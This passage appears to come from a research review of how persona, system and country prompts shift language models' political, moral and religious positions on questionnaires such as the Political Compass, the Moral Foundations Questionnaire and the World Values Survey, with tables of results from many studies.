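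Instructions in the system prompt had little effect on most models. Asking for a left or right position changed few answers, in no consistent direction. Adding the left's or the right's positions on nine topics moved most models mainly on personal freedom. Bianchi and colleagues then put examples in the user's message, showing the model four other questions before each test question, with the answers a left-wing or right-wing person would give. The examples moved the models much more, and mostly on economic freedom. This shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine. The examples weren't especially economic, since the nine topics included abortion, guns, same-sex marriage and the death penalty.

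The result's apparent support for the common hypothesis weakened when the team reversed the test questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. Most models then shifted by more than before, but in the wrong direction. Only Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano kept moving in the expected direction. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar tests in training. A simpler possibility is that the examples changed how readily a model said yes, whatever the question meant.

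A final experiment mixed both wordings, used nine examples and covered six languages. Most of the models now moved mainly on personal freedom, rather than on economics as before. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved noticeably on both axes in every language, while Llama 3.3 70B barely moved on either in English. The team had also replaced the smallest models with larger ones, so the balanced wording may not fully explain the shift. Still, the earlier result for economics is weak evidence because most of the models that produced it failed the reversed questions.

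Bianchi and colleagues found a weak effect of system prompts, while the audit by Bućan and colleagues found a very large one. Bianchi and colleagues used much shorter instructions, and many of the models they tested were small and old, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The newest models they tested, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, did respond to system prompts on both axes, although the shift was much weaker in the average probability of "yes" than in the count of most likely answers.

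### Moral instructions and their political effects

Political persona prompts usually state the political position the model should take. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a moral outlook and measured how their positions on the Political Compass Test changed. They tested 12 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.2. In one type of prompt, they told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected a value, such as care or purity. In another, they described its morals through a set of answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

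Each number below is the average score after endorsing a foundation minus the average score after rejecting it, so it also compares two opposite prompts. A negative number means a shift to the economic left or towards the libertarian end.

| Foundation | Direct statement: economic | Direct statement: social | Questionnaire answers: economic | Questionnaire answers: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −7.26 | −5.47 | −5.76 | −3.67 |
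| Fairness | −6.54 | −4.26 | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.02 | +8.61 | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.91 | +9.12 | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.76 | +7.17 | +0.61 | +4.83 |

Care and fairness move economic positions more, while loyalty, authority and purity move social positions more, so neither axis is easier to move in general here. This is what one would expect if models infer what a person with the stated morals would believe. Care for the vulnerable has obvious implications for welfare and healthcare. The compass also has six questions about sex and five about religion, which are non-economic topics that matter to someone who prizes purity.

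The purity row fits poorly with the common hypothesis. If models refused to act on purity, endorsing or rejecting it should have made little difference to their politics, but the direct statement moved the social score by more than a third of the scale. Yuan and colleagues used purity as the instruction and measured political answers, so this result doesn't measure how far purity itself can move.

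Some of the averages are small partly because models shifted in opposite directions. Under the direct statement about purity, only slightly more models moved right on economics than moved left. By contrast, all 12 models moved in the authoritarian direction on the social axis when the statement was about loyalty or authority.

The care prompt did not mention taxes, markets or the state, yet on average it moved models towards both the economic left and the libertarian end. Comparing results on each axis separately misses this link.

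## Positions that models adopt together and combinations they miss

If a prompt about care also shifts a model toward left-wing economics and libertarian answers, a dimension can look hard to move because of its links to other dimensions. For example, a model that fails to answer as an authoritarian might be unable to adopt authoritarian views at all, or it might adopt them easily in a right-wing persona and lose them in a left-wing one. Distinguishing these cases requires compound personas, which state several positions at once, and these must include combinations that are unusual in politics.

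### Four corners of the Political Compass

Debevc and colleagues had eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, answer the Political Compass Test as a libertarian leftist, a libertarian rightist, an authoritarian leftist, an authoritarian rightist and a centrist. They used 300 prompt combinations for each persona, covering 14 languages and ten wordings of the persona, so the results don't depend on a single phrase. Five of the wordings were bare labels and five were longer descriptions of the persona's principles.

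The models were worst at playing the authoritarian leftist. Gemma 3 1B was at chance under every persona. The other seven models averaged 0.74 in directional agreement on the economic items but only 0.48 on the social ones, just below chance. Gemma 3 27B was the only model above 0.50 on the social items, at 0.53. But it reached 0.81 on those items as an authoritarian rightist, so it could give authoritarian answers.

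The next table shows the average of the published results for the seven models, converted to the share of answers on the right-wing or authoritarian side. The differences discussed below the table are based on the unrounded averages.

| Persona | Economic answers on the right | Social answers on the authoritarian side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Centrist | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Libertarian left | 0.30 | 0.21 |
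| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The models respond to the authoritarian half of a persona nearly as much when the persona is left-wing as when it is right-wing. Changing the persona from libertarian to authoritarian raises the share of authoritarian answers by 0.27 if it is left-wing and by 0.30 if it is right-wing. But the economic half also affects the answers to social questions. Changing the persona from left to right raises the authoritarian share by 0.16 if it is libertarian and by 0.19 if it is authoritarian. The two halves of a left-wing authoritarian persona therefore push the social answers in opposite directions, and the answers end up near the middle.

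Economic answers hardly depend on the persona's social position. Changing the persona from left to right moves them by 0.38 when it is libertarian and 0.36 when it is authoritarian, while changing it from libertarian to authoritarian moves them by less than 0.07.

The dimension that looks easier to move therefore depends on which positions are compared. Between the libertarian left and the authoritarian right, a familiar pair of opposites, social answers shift by 0.45 and economic answers by 0.31. Between the authoritarian left and the libertarian right, social answers shift by only 0.11 and economic answers by 0.43. Gemma 3 27B shows the same reversal on its own. Its social answers shift by 0.75 and its economic answers by 0.61 for the first pair, compared with 0.23 and 0.74 for the second. Bernardelle and colleagues used only the first pair in their experiment with three-word labels, which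 may be another reason they found larger shifts on the social axis than on the economic one.

Directional agreement also doesn't account for how much each item affects the test's score, but this makes little difference here. When Debevc and colleagues weighted the items by this effect, the averages for the authoritarian leftist were 0.75 and 0.48.

### A failure of the model or of the test?

In a separate English-only experiment, the models wrote a short answer in their own words before they chose an option. They almost never refused, but when answering as authoritarian leftists, they gave some answers that the test counts as libertarian. For example, Gemma 3 27B appealed to socialist equality and class solidarity to reject a statement about racial superiority. It also rejected "an eye for an eye" and recommended rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. Gemma 3 12B cited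 poverty, inequality and restorative justice to argue against putting punishment first.

The answer about race looks like a problem with the test, because someone can be authoritarian without giving the answer that the test counts as authoritarian. Communist one-party states condemned racism in their official doctrine, and a socialist who wants an all-powerful state has no particular reason to think one race superior to another.

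The answers about punishment are harder to defend. Authoritarian governments of the left have imprisoned and executed people on a huge scale, and support for restorative justice seems more typical of a present-day social democrat than a Stalinist. The models seem to have given the persona the views of the leftists most common in their training data. Debevc and colleagues selected these explanations as illustrations, so the explanations don't show how often either kind of answer occurs.

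The test may also be flawed in another way. Sakhawat and colleagues found that its social score reflects progressive or conservative views more than views on authority. If that also holds when models play personas, an authoritarian leftist who is progressive about race, sex and religion will score near the middle, however strongly they believe in state control. A questionnaire that scores authority and tradition separately would show whether models can play such a person.

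### Compound personas on a test with separate axes

Bućan and colleagues ran two small follow-ups to their audit with the same models and questionnaire, but with personas about 200 words long that each combined positions on two axes. The first follow-up combined economics with government. Its personas included the Vanguard Collectivist, an authoritarian leftist, and the Order-Bound Capitalist, an authoritarian rightist. The second combined economics with society, with personas such as the Faithful Distributist, who is left-wing and traditional. Each model answered the questionnaire five times per persona. Each persona had only one wording, so the exact figures are less certain than in the main audit.

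In the first follow-up, four of the seven models (GPT-5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview) landed in all four requested quadrants, including the authoritarian left, so they could play a leftist who favours a powerful state. Every model stayed progressive as the Vanguard Collectivist, scoring above 60 on the society axis, where 100 is the progress end. On the Political Compass, the same answers might well have looked like a failure to become authoritarian. But the four models are much more capable than those Debevc and colleagues tested, so ability may explain part of the difference.

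Bućan and colleagues measured how much of a plane each model could reach by joining its four average positions into a quadrilateral and calculating the area. They also compared each model's average distance from the two familiar corners with its distance from the two unfamiliar ones. The familiar corners are the libertarian left and authoritarian right on the government plane, and the progressive left and traditional right on the society plane. A positive advantage in the table means the model came closer to the familiar corners.

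| Model | Area reached, economic–government | Area reached, economic–society | Familiar advantage, economic–government | Familiar advantage, economic–society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 38.7% | 32.5% | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 32.9% | −0.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 23.2% | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3% | 11.3% | 10.7 | 10.4 |
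| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 14.5% | 10.6% | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.8% | 12.7% | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The areas understate how far the models can move. On 100-point axes, a square covering 38.7% of the plane has sides of 62 points, and one covering 10.6% has sides of 33 points. The areas are also minimum estimates, because four personas can't trace the whole region a model could reach.

Even so, models seem to move much less when asked for two positions at once. In the main audit, opposite single-axis personas moved the models an average of 81 points apart on economics and 79 on government. If models could combine those positions freely, they would cover about 64% of the plane, but in the follow-up they covered an average of 26%. The same rough calculation for the economic–society plane gives 45%, but the actual figure was 21%. The compound personas were new texts, so their wording may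 explain some of this difference.

Models fall short of both familiar and unfamiliar combinations. On the government plane, they ended an average of 35 points from the familiar corners and 41 from the unfamiliar ones. On the society plane, the averages were 35 and 45. The centre of each plane is 71 points from every corner. Models therefore get closer to familiar combinations, especially when tradition is involved, but unfamiliarity accounts for only part of the remaining distance.

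The models' starting position explains only a small part of the familiar advantage. A model that ignored every persona and stayed at 60 on both axes, roughly where these models begin, would average 70.7 points from the familiar corners and 72.1 from the unfamiliar ones, a gap of 1.4 points. The actual gaps average 5 points on the government plane and 10 on the society plane.

The first follow-up also shifted scores on the society axis, which its personas didn't mention. Each model's highest and lowest society scores were between 32 and 62 points apart, compared with 50 to 83 points on economics, which the personas did mention. With the Order-Bound Capitalist persona, all seven models crossed the middle of the society axis to the traditional side, scoring between 20 and 39. None crossed with the Vanguard Collectivist, who shares the belief in authority, or with the libertarian capitalist.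 The models became traditional only when the persona combined belief in authority with capitalism, as a conventional conservative profile does. This was a side effect, but people would probably also guess that an order-bound capitalist was socially traditional.

### Economic and social directions inside models

Linked answers could mean that a model doesn't distinguish the dimensions internally. Hu, Yang and colleagues examined this in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025, published at AAAI 2026). They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write left-wing and right-wing statements about them, covering the four dimensions of 8values, including the civil one (liberty to authority). For each dimension and layer, they then looked for the direction in the model's activations that best separated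 left-wing from right-wing statements.

A simple linear readout classified new statements by which side they were on. Using the best layer in each of the eight models, it was right on average for 97% of economic statements, 94% of society statements and 89% of civil ones. Accuracy was lowest on the civil dimension in all eight models. One reason may be the choice of topics, which included guns and abortion. In American politics, the left doesn't favor individual liberty on every such issue, so "left means liberty" is a confusing label.

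Hu and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In layer 8 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, one method gave a similarity of 0.85 between the directions for economic equality and civil authority. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17.

The later figure is more informative than the first, and it suggests that the two concepts are close to independent by the time the model is about to answer. The first figure could mean that the model closely associates left-wing economics with a strong state, even though models struggle to express that combination. But the early layers barely separated left-wing statements from right-wing ones, so the first figure may instead reflect something else the statements share, such as style.

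In between, at layer 20, statements in favour of markets still mixed with statements in favour of liberty more than with other kinds. An association like this could explain why three small models in the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues moved right on economics when they played a "left leaning libertarian". The connection is speculative because Llama 3.1 8B, the model most closely related to the one in this example, wasn't one of the three.

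A persona prompt can push a model along several directions at once, so its answers on different issues can shift together even when it represents those issues separately. For example, a model may represent "left-wing" and "progressive" as different things and still infer that a left-wing character is progressive. A good test would be to push a model along the economic direction alone and then ask it social questions. The steering experiments by Hu and colleagues concentrated on economic statements. When pushed towards the market side, for example, Mistral 7B enthusiastically defended inherited wealth, and a slightly stronger push made its sentences incoherent. This shows that the economic direction affects economic opinions, but not whether it also affects social ones.

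### Linked questions or linked views?

The questionnaire might create some of these links. Bućan and colleagues point out that individual items count towards more than one axis. If an item stated that the government should enforce religious morals, a model that agreed would gain points for both authority and tradition, and no pattern of answers could fully separate the two. The corners of the plane would then be empty partly because the scoring makes them hard to reach.

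In the reconstruction of the Political Compass by Debevc and colleagues, no item counts towards both axes, so shared scoring can't explain the results. The questions could still be related in content. For example, a proposition about crime may count only towards the social axis but still make a socialist think about poverty.

A better check is to ask people and models the same questions. Links between answers that come from the questions themselves should appear in both, so any excess in the models must have another source. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) made this comparison with three American surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents, had the models answer the survey questions, and measured how strongly answers on different subjects, such as climate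 policy and veterans' health care, were linked.

The models' answers on different subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Two separate samples of real people differed by less than 10% on this measure, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Party also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which the team tested in October 2026, so the problem hasn't obviously gone away in newer models. But unlike the other two models, it answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent.

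*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports even larger differences on some questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in a model.

People's economic and social views are loosely correlated. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed three collections of real conversations with chatbots and found a correlation of 0.21 to 0.36 between the economic and social positions that users expressed. A model that treats a person's economic views as strong evidence of their social views exaggerates this relationship.

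These comparisons make it unlikely that the questions are the whole explanation, but they don't show how much the questions contribute to the results on the Political Compass or 8values. Measuring that would require giving the same compound personas a third questionnaire, in which no item counts twice, and comparing their answers with those of real people who hold the unusual combinations. If the familiar combinations kept their advantage even relative to those people, the cause would be the models, whereas if the advantage disappeared, the earlier questionnaires would be the more likely cause.

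Models have the same difficulty with individuals who hold mixed views. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they care more about a stable power grid. Models tend to replace such a view with a typical activist's. When three small open models received only a backstory from an American survey panel, each predicted 13.8% of the respondents' political answers correctly. A method that combined extra training with a simulated conversation raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 48.4%.

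Asking for variety is a poor way to get models to combine views as people do. Bang and colleagues tried telling models that real people often hold mixed views, and also tried making the models' choice of answers more random. Both methods weakened the correlation between views on different issues, but mainly because the same simulated person stopped answering the same question consistently. It worked better to tell each persona how its views on a particular issue differed from those of most people with similar politics. With the Qwen model's answers adjusted to be about as consistent as real people's, this method lowered the correlation from 1.66 to 1.10 times the human level. The improvement didn't spread to issues that the prompt left out, so a prompt for an authoritarian leftist who favors harsh criminal sentences may have to state that view on sentencing.

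## Moral foundations and religiosity

The Political Compass and 8values don't measure purity or religiosity, so they can test only part of the common hypothesis. Researchers have tested the rest with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey. In the largest role-play experiment, purity varied more than any other foundation, and in the main country experiment, religiosity gained most. Some evidence goes against the hypothesis, most of it from models released in 2024 or earlier.

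### Purity across a hundred personas

Costa and colleagues published their role-play experiment in November 2025 and later revised it. They tested 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model received 30,000 requests (30 items, 100 personas, ten repeats), with one item per request so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

The table shows susceptibility, which is how much a model's average ratings vary from one persona to another, for each foundation. Costa and colleagues report the figures for each model. The averages in the second column are calculated from those figures and don't appear in the paper.

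| Foundation | Average susceptibility, 15 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Care | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Authority | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| Loyalty | 0.89 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Purity | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.41 |

Of the five moral foundations, purity varies most overall, about 1.8 times as much as fairness. This is the opposite of what the common hypothesis predicts. Purity varied more than both care and fairness in all 15 models. It varied most of the five foundations in ten models, and loyalty varied most in the other five.

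Random variation explains very little of the result. DeepSeek V3 gave the least stable purity ratings: repeated answers by the same persona typically varied by 0.45 points. Averaging ten answers cuts that to about 0.14, and subtracting this remaining variation would lower the model's purity figure by about 0.01.

The choice of personas could matter more, but these came from PersonaHub, which Bernardelle and colleagues also used, and most of the descriptions mention little more than a job or a hobby. Only about four of the 100 touch on religion: a deeply religious relative, a pastor, a pianist who plays gospel music, and someone with strong views about Christmas. If those four had raised purity by 2.5 points and the other 96 had not changed it, susceptibility would have been about 0.5, half the actual figure. So the models must also have given different purity ratings for personas such as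 app developers and tour guides.

This questionnaire may still exaggerate how much easier purity is to shift than care and fairness, because the models rate those two above 4 out of 5 even without a persona, which leaves little room for an increase.

Costa and colleagues single out three personas that shifted the ratings, averaged over the models, a long way in different directions. One is "A traditionalist who firmly believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December". The others are a hardcore fan of the Turkish football club Galatasaray and a statistician who worries about people misreading a technique for simplifying data.

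| Foundation | No persona | Christmas traditionalist | Galatasaray fan | Sceptical statistician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.11 | 4.20 | 4.12 | 2.91 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.61 | 4.66 | 3.51 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 3.96 | 4.74 | 1.63 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 4.58 | 3.18 | 1.64 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 4.40 | 3.03 | 1.02 |

The traditionalist persona, which is twelve words about Christmas, raises purity by 2.45 points and authority by 2.03, each about four-fifths of the distance from the baseline to the top of the scale. The most extreme economic personas in the audit by Bućan and colleagues covered about the same share of the distance on their axis, but they were a couple of hundred words long. The comparison is rough, because the scales and models differ and this traditionalist stands out among a hundred personas.

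The description doesn't mention chastity, disgust, obedience or rank. The models seem to have inferred views on these mostly from the word "traditionalist". They may have inferred too much, since moderate Americans average 2.10 on purity and a preference about the calendar is weak evidence for a rating of 4.40. The statistician result is even stranger, because that persona cut the purity rating almost in half, although caution about a statistical technique isn't evidence of anyone's views on chastity.

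A model could also resist by refusing to answer, but such resistance would be partly hidden here because Costa and colleagues dropped a persona from a model's results if the model never gave a valid rating for some item. Most of the failures they describe, though, were formatting errors in which the answer began with a phrase instead of a number. The two personas that caused the most trouble were a researcher who studies moose and a designer of language courses, so moral objections probably didn't cause the failures.

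### Simulated conservatives and real ones

Ratings can vary widely between personas and still be inaccurate. To check them, a researcher needs human answers to compare them with, and political groups are the obvious choice because psychologists have measured their moral foundations many times.

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with the 2,212 volunteers in a 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few safety restrictions. The models rated their agreement with moral statements, first without a persona and then from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative.

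Asking the models to answer as a liberal changed their answers significantly and brought them closer to those of human liberals. The conservative persona produced a weaker match with human conservatives, and the answers stayed surprisingly close to those the models gave with no persona. This gives some support to the common hypothesis, because conservatives differ most from liberals on the foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. The instruction not to centre or emphasise the ideology may have weakened the conservative prompt, but the liberal prompt included the same instruction and still had a clear effect.

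In a third condition, Smith-Vaniz and colleagues added 14 detailed characters for each side, based on survey data about the typical age, religion, education and finances of American liberals and conservatives. One of the conservatives is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa and is losing customers to big chains. Adding these details made the answers match human data less closely. On purity and authority, the answers differed significantly from those of every human group in the comparison.

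This doesn't prove that purity and authority resist steering, because a simulated character can miss the human average by overshooting as easily as by undershooting. The Christmas traditionalist shows how large an effect a small detail can have. The human averages are also a questionable standard for such specific people. One of the liberal characters is a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico whose business is struggling. Liberals like her may well care more about purity than the average liberal does. If so, a model that raised her purity rating would be right but would look less accurate.

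An older experiment shows that the errors in a model's imitation of conservatives needn't involve purity. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) tested a version of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. With no persona, its ratings were already close to those of one group of human conservatives, with differences totaling 1.23 points across the five foundations. The instruction "You are politically conservative" made the match worse. In particular, the model gave less weight to fairness, which human conservatives value strongly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

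The same persona gave $24 on average when a simulated conversation invited it to donate to the charity Save the Children, compared with $93 for the model without a persona. It declined to give anything in seven of ten runs. Abdulhai and colleagues point to research in which American conservatives gave more than liberals, so this difference wasn't realistic.

They also tested which sentences raised each foundation's score most relative to the others. The most effective one for purity was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which sounds much more like a statement about authority. GPT-3 seems to conflate the two concerns, or at least to link them closely. Prompts can shift such a model's purity score a lot without the model capturing much of what purity means.

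*Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) compares the scores of models playing political personas with those of American and Korean participants, and warns against replacing human participants with simulated ones. That warning applies whether the simulated conservatives are too conservative or not conservative enough. But the direction of the error matters a great deal for judging which dimensions move, and an overall measure of mismatch does not show it.

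### Tradition and security in Schwartz's theory

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values allows another test of whether traditional attitudes resist change. Schwartz arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Tradition, conformity and security form a group called *conservation*, which overlaps considerably with the binding foundations. Self-direction (independence) and stimulation (a taste for novelty) sit on the opposite side.

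In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince wrote two personas for each of the ten values, one that embraces the value and one that rejects it, using three descriptive words for each persona. GPT-4o mini then completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire 300 times as each persona. For comparison, it also answered as "a neutral individual".

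Every persona moved its value in the requested direction from that neutral starting point. Tradition gave the clearest result, with a t-value of 155 for the persona that embraces it and −102 for the one that rejects it, so GPT-4o mini could answer as either a traditional or an untraditional person. But tradition didn't necessarily move further than a value like hedonism. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so a model that answers very consistently can produce a huge t-value from a modest shift.

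Security was the value that shifted only partway. Hyland and colleagues also compared the personas with the median for people in 49 cultural groups. The persona that embraces security still scored below that median on the security of society, while the persona that rejects security scored above it on personal security. Both scores had moved in the intended direction from the neutral persona's, but not far enough to cross the median. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been incomplete or that people give security more weight than this model does.

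Their scoring may also have contributed. They measured each value relative to the average of the persona's other answers, so a persona that rates nearly everything low can still get a relatively high score for security. In any case, one exception on security in a small model from 2024 is weak evidence for a general claim about tradition and authority.

The personas also changed values that their descriptions didn't mention. Personas that rejected self-direction or stimulation answered much like those that embraced tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz's theory predicts this, since people who dislike novelty tend to value custom. Someone can therefore make this model more traditional without mentioning tradition.

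All these results come from questionnaires, and a shift on a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks. *IROTE* compares several methods of prompting for a value, one of which gives the model a life story that fits it. With such backstories, GPT-4o's average score on a newer moral foundations questionnaire rose from 7.53 to 9.22. But its score on a sentence-completion test designed to elicit violations of the same foundations improved only from 65.9 to 62.2 (lower is better). Another method, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that work best, lowered that score to 45.7.

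The backstories worked much better for Schwartz's values. On questions about controversial topics, they raised GPT-4o's score from 33.6 to 93.1. *IROTE*'s explanation is that a life story conveys personal motives well but social norms poorly, because norms depend on context. The two kinds of values might really differ in steerability, but the tests for them also differed.

These are averages over all the foundations, so they can't show whether purity carried over worse than the others. In one example involving purity, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, was given a backstory meant to make it value sanctity, and it wrote a passage that ended with the main character questioning their faith. Given a shorter prompt that combined a description of the value with relevant experiences, the same model described a work of art as a divine creation.

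### Countries where purity falls short

The best evidence that models move too little on purity comes from their predictions about whole populations. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa et al., 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies than about others, and did especially badly on the Middle East.

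Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the survey questions, and ran similar tests with Llama and Gemini models. The models underestimated purity in most countries, particularly less Westernised ones. The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and queried the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

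The common hypothesis more or less predicts this for purity, but it fits the other dimensions less well. According to Dolan, the models also underestimated equality, the value in this survey closest to left-wing economics, and tended to overestimate authority in Western countries. If underestimating a value counts as resistance, equality was resistant along with purity, but authority was not resistant in the West.

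An underestimate also doesn't show how far the models moved. Suppose a model rates purity 2 out of 5 by default and 4 when answering for Nigeria, while real Nigerians average 4.5. The model still underestimates purity, but it has moved two points. Measuring that movement requires the model's default rating as well as the human answers.

### Religiosity under country prompts

In 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B on World Values Survey questions, for countries including Jordan, India, Kenya and Canada. The baseline was each model's answer in English with no country mentioned. The team then asked the questions in the language of the survey interviews, either alone or with one of three additions: a mention of the user's country, an instruction to role-play someone from it, or a request to predict how someone from it would answer.

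Translating the question moved three of the four models slightly further from the people surveyed in that language than they had been in English, and moved Gemini only slightly closer. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found something similar when they compared a multilingual model with two large values surveys. Its moral judgments varied with the language, but the variation didn't preserve the real differences between countries.

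To compare topics, Wedgwood and colleagues assigned most of the questions to ten axes and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The religiosity axis includes belief in God and the importance of God in a person's life. The axis for economic interventionism covers redistribution and the state's responsibility for people's welfare. These are the gains in agreement when the models predicted someone else's answer:

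| Model | Religiosity | Economic interventionism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.384 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.360 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.266 | 0.067 |

Religiosity was the easiest axis for all four models. GPT-5.4 gained more than twice as much on it as on economic interventionism, and Qwen nearly seven times as much. Claude's economic answers moved slightly away from those of the people surveyed, by 0.037, while it improved most clearly on questions about religion and science. These results contradict the common hypothesis that economic values are easier to shift than religiosity, at least for predictions about countries.

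GPT-5.4's answers on religion must have moved by at least 0.384 on average, since a gain can't exceed the displacement. The average for all its answers under the same prompt was 0.261. The two figures come from slightly different scoring methods, but religious answers seem to have moved further than most. The gain in economics doesn't show how far those answers moved, because they may have moved a long way in the wrong direction and gained little as a result.

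The results also depend on which economic questions are used. Wedgwood and colleagues have a separate axis for prioritizing work, growth and material security, on which Gemini gained 0.256, almost as much as on religiosity. When they grouped the questions by subject instead, GPT-5.4 gained 0.111 on economic fairness, work and living conditions and 0.187 on religion and science, while Gemini gained 0.130 and 0.175. The gains on religion and science were still larger, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

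The results for authority are less clear. The experiment's traditional authority axis covers duty, obedience and conformity. All four models gained less on it than on religiosity, which was exceptionally easy to shift, but Wedgwood and colleagues show these results only in a chart, without exact numbers. They don't name the axis among the clear successes or the persistent failures, so there is no sign that it was one of the hardest to shift.

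The worst cases were trust in institutions and views on democracy, which the common hypothesis doesn't mention. Qwen's predictions moved slightly away from real answers in both categories. GPT-5.4 greatly exaggerated how trusting Indians are by world standards, and it missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Wedgwood and colleagues think that models do well where differences between countries are widely recognised and badly where they need to know about particular institutions. That sounds right, because most people could guess that Jordanians are more religious than Canadians, but far fewer could say which of the two trusts its civil service more.

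### A secular starting point leaves more to gain

Models also had more room to gain on religiosity because they started further from the target, which has little to do with willingness or knowledge. A model that gives fairly secular answers by default starts far from the people of Egypt or Jordan, whereas its default on redistribution may already be near a country's average. GPT-5.4's average gap on religiosity must have been at least 0.384 at the start, because it gained that much. The published gains aren't divided by the starting gap, so they don't show on which axis the models closed a larger share of it.

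The pattern across countries fits this explanation. In the three Arabic-speaking countries, average gains over all questions ranged from 0.036 for Claude to 0.121 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 there, but no more than 0.025 in Great Britain, Canada or the United States. Three of the four models had their largest gains in Jordan. Wedgwood and colleagues note that the countries with the largest gains differ from English-speaking defaults in several ways at once.

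Activation steering can produce the same effect. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, the main method raised Mistral 7B's average agreement with twelve Chinese social values by 19.9 points in Chinese, from a starting score of 63.6, but by only 1.8 points in Russian, from 91.4. Since the model and the values were the same, the difference probably does not mean that the values themselves are easier to shift in Chinese.

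But a large gap isn't enough, because the model also needs information about which way to move and how far. GPT-5.4 failed to close the large gap on China's high institutional trust. On religiosity, by contrast, it broadly reproduced the order of the countries, placing the Arabic-speaking ones well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. It wouldn't have produced this pattern by simply giving more religious answers whenever a prompt mentioned a foreign country.

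The starting gap also helps reconcile these results with the errors Zewail and colleagues found. Country prompts can help most in the Middle East and still leave the largest errors there, because the models start so far from the region's values. Newer models may also have improved, and purity isn't the same as religiosity, since someone who considers God very important might still rate disgust as morally irrelevant.

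*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation of 107 countries in which country prompts reduced bias for roughly 71% to 81% of them and failed to reduce it for the rest.

### Predicting a believer's answer and answering as a believer

The gains on religiosity come from prompts that ask for a prediction, and predicting a view is different from adopting it. An atheist can correctly say that most Jordanians would call God very important without becoming more religious. Similarly, a model's accurate prediction shows that it has learned who tends to be devout, but not that an instruction would get it to argue for faith in its own voice, or to keep doing so through a long conversation.

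The results from Wedgwood and colleagues show that the distinction matters in practice. These are the average gains over all questions:

| Model | "Answer as if you are from..." | "How do you think someone from... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

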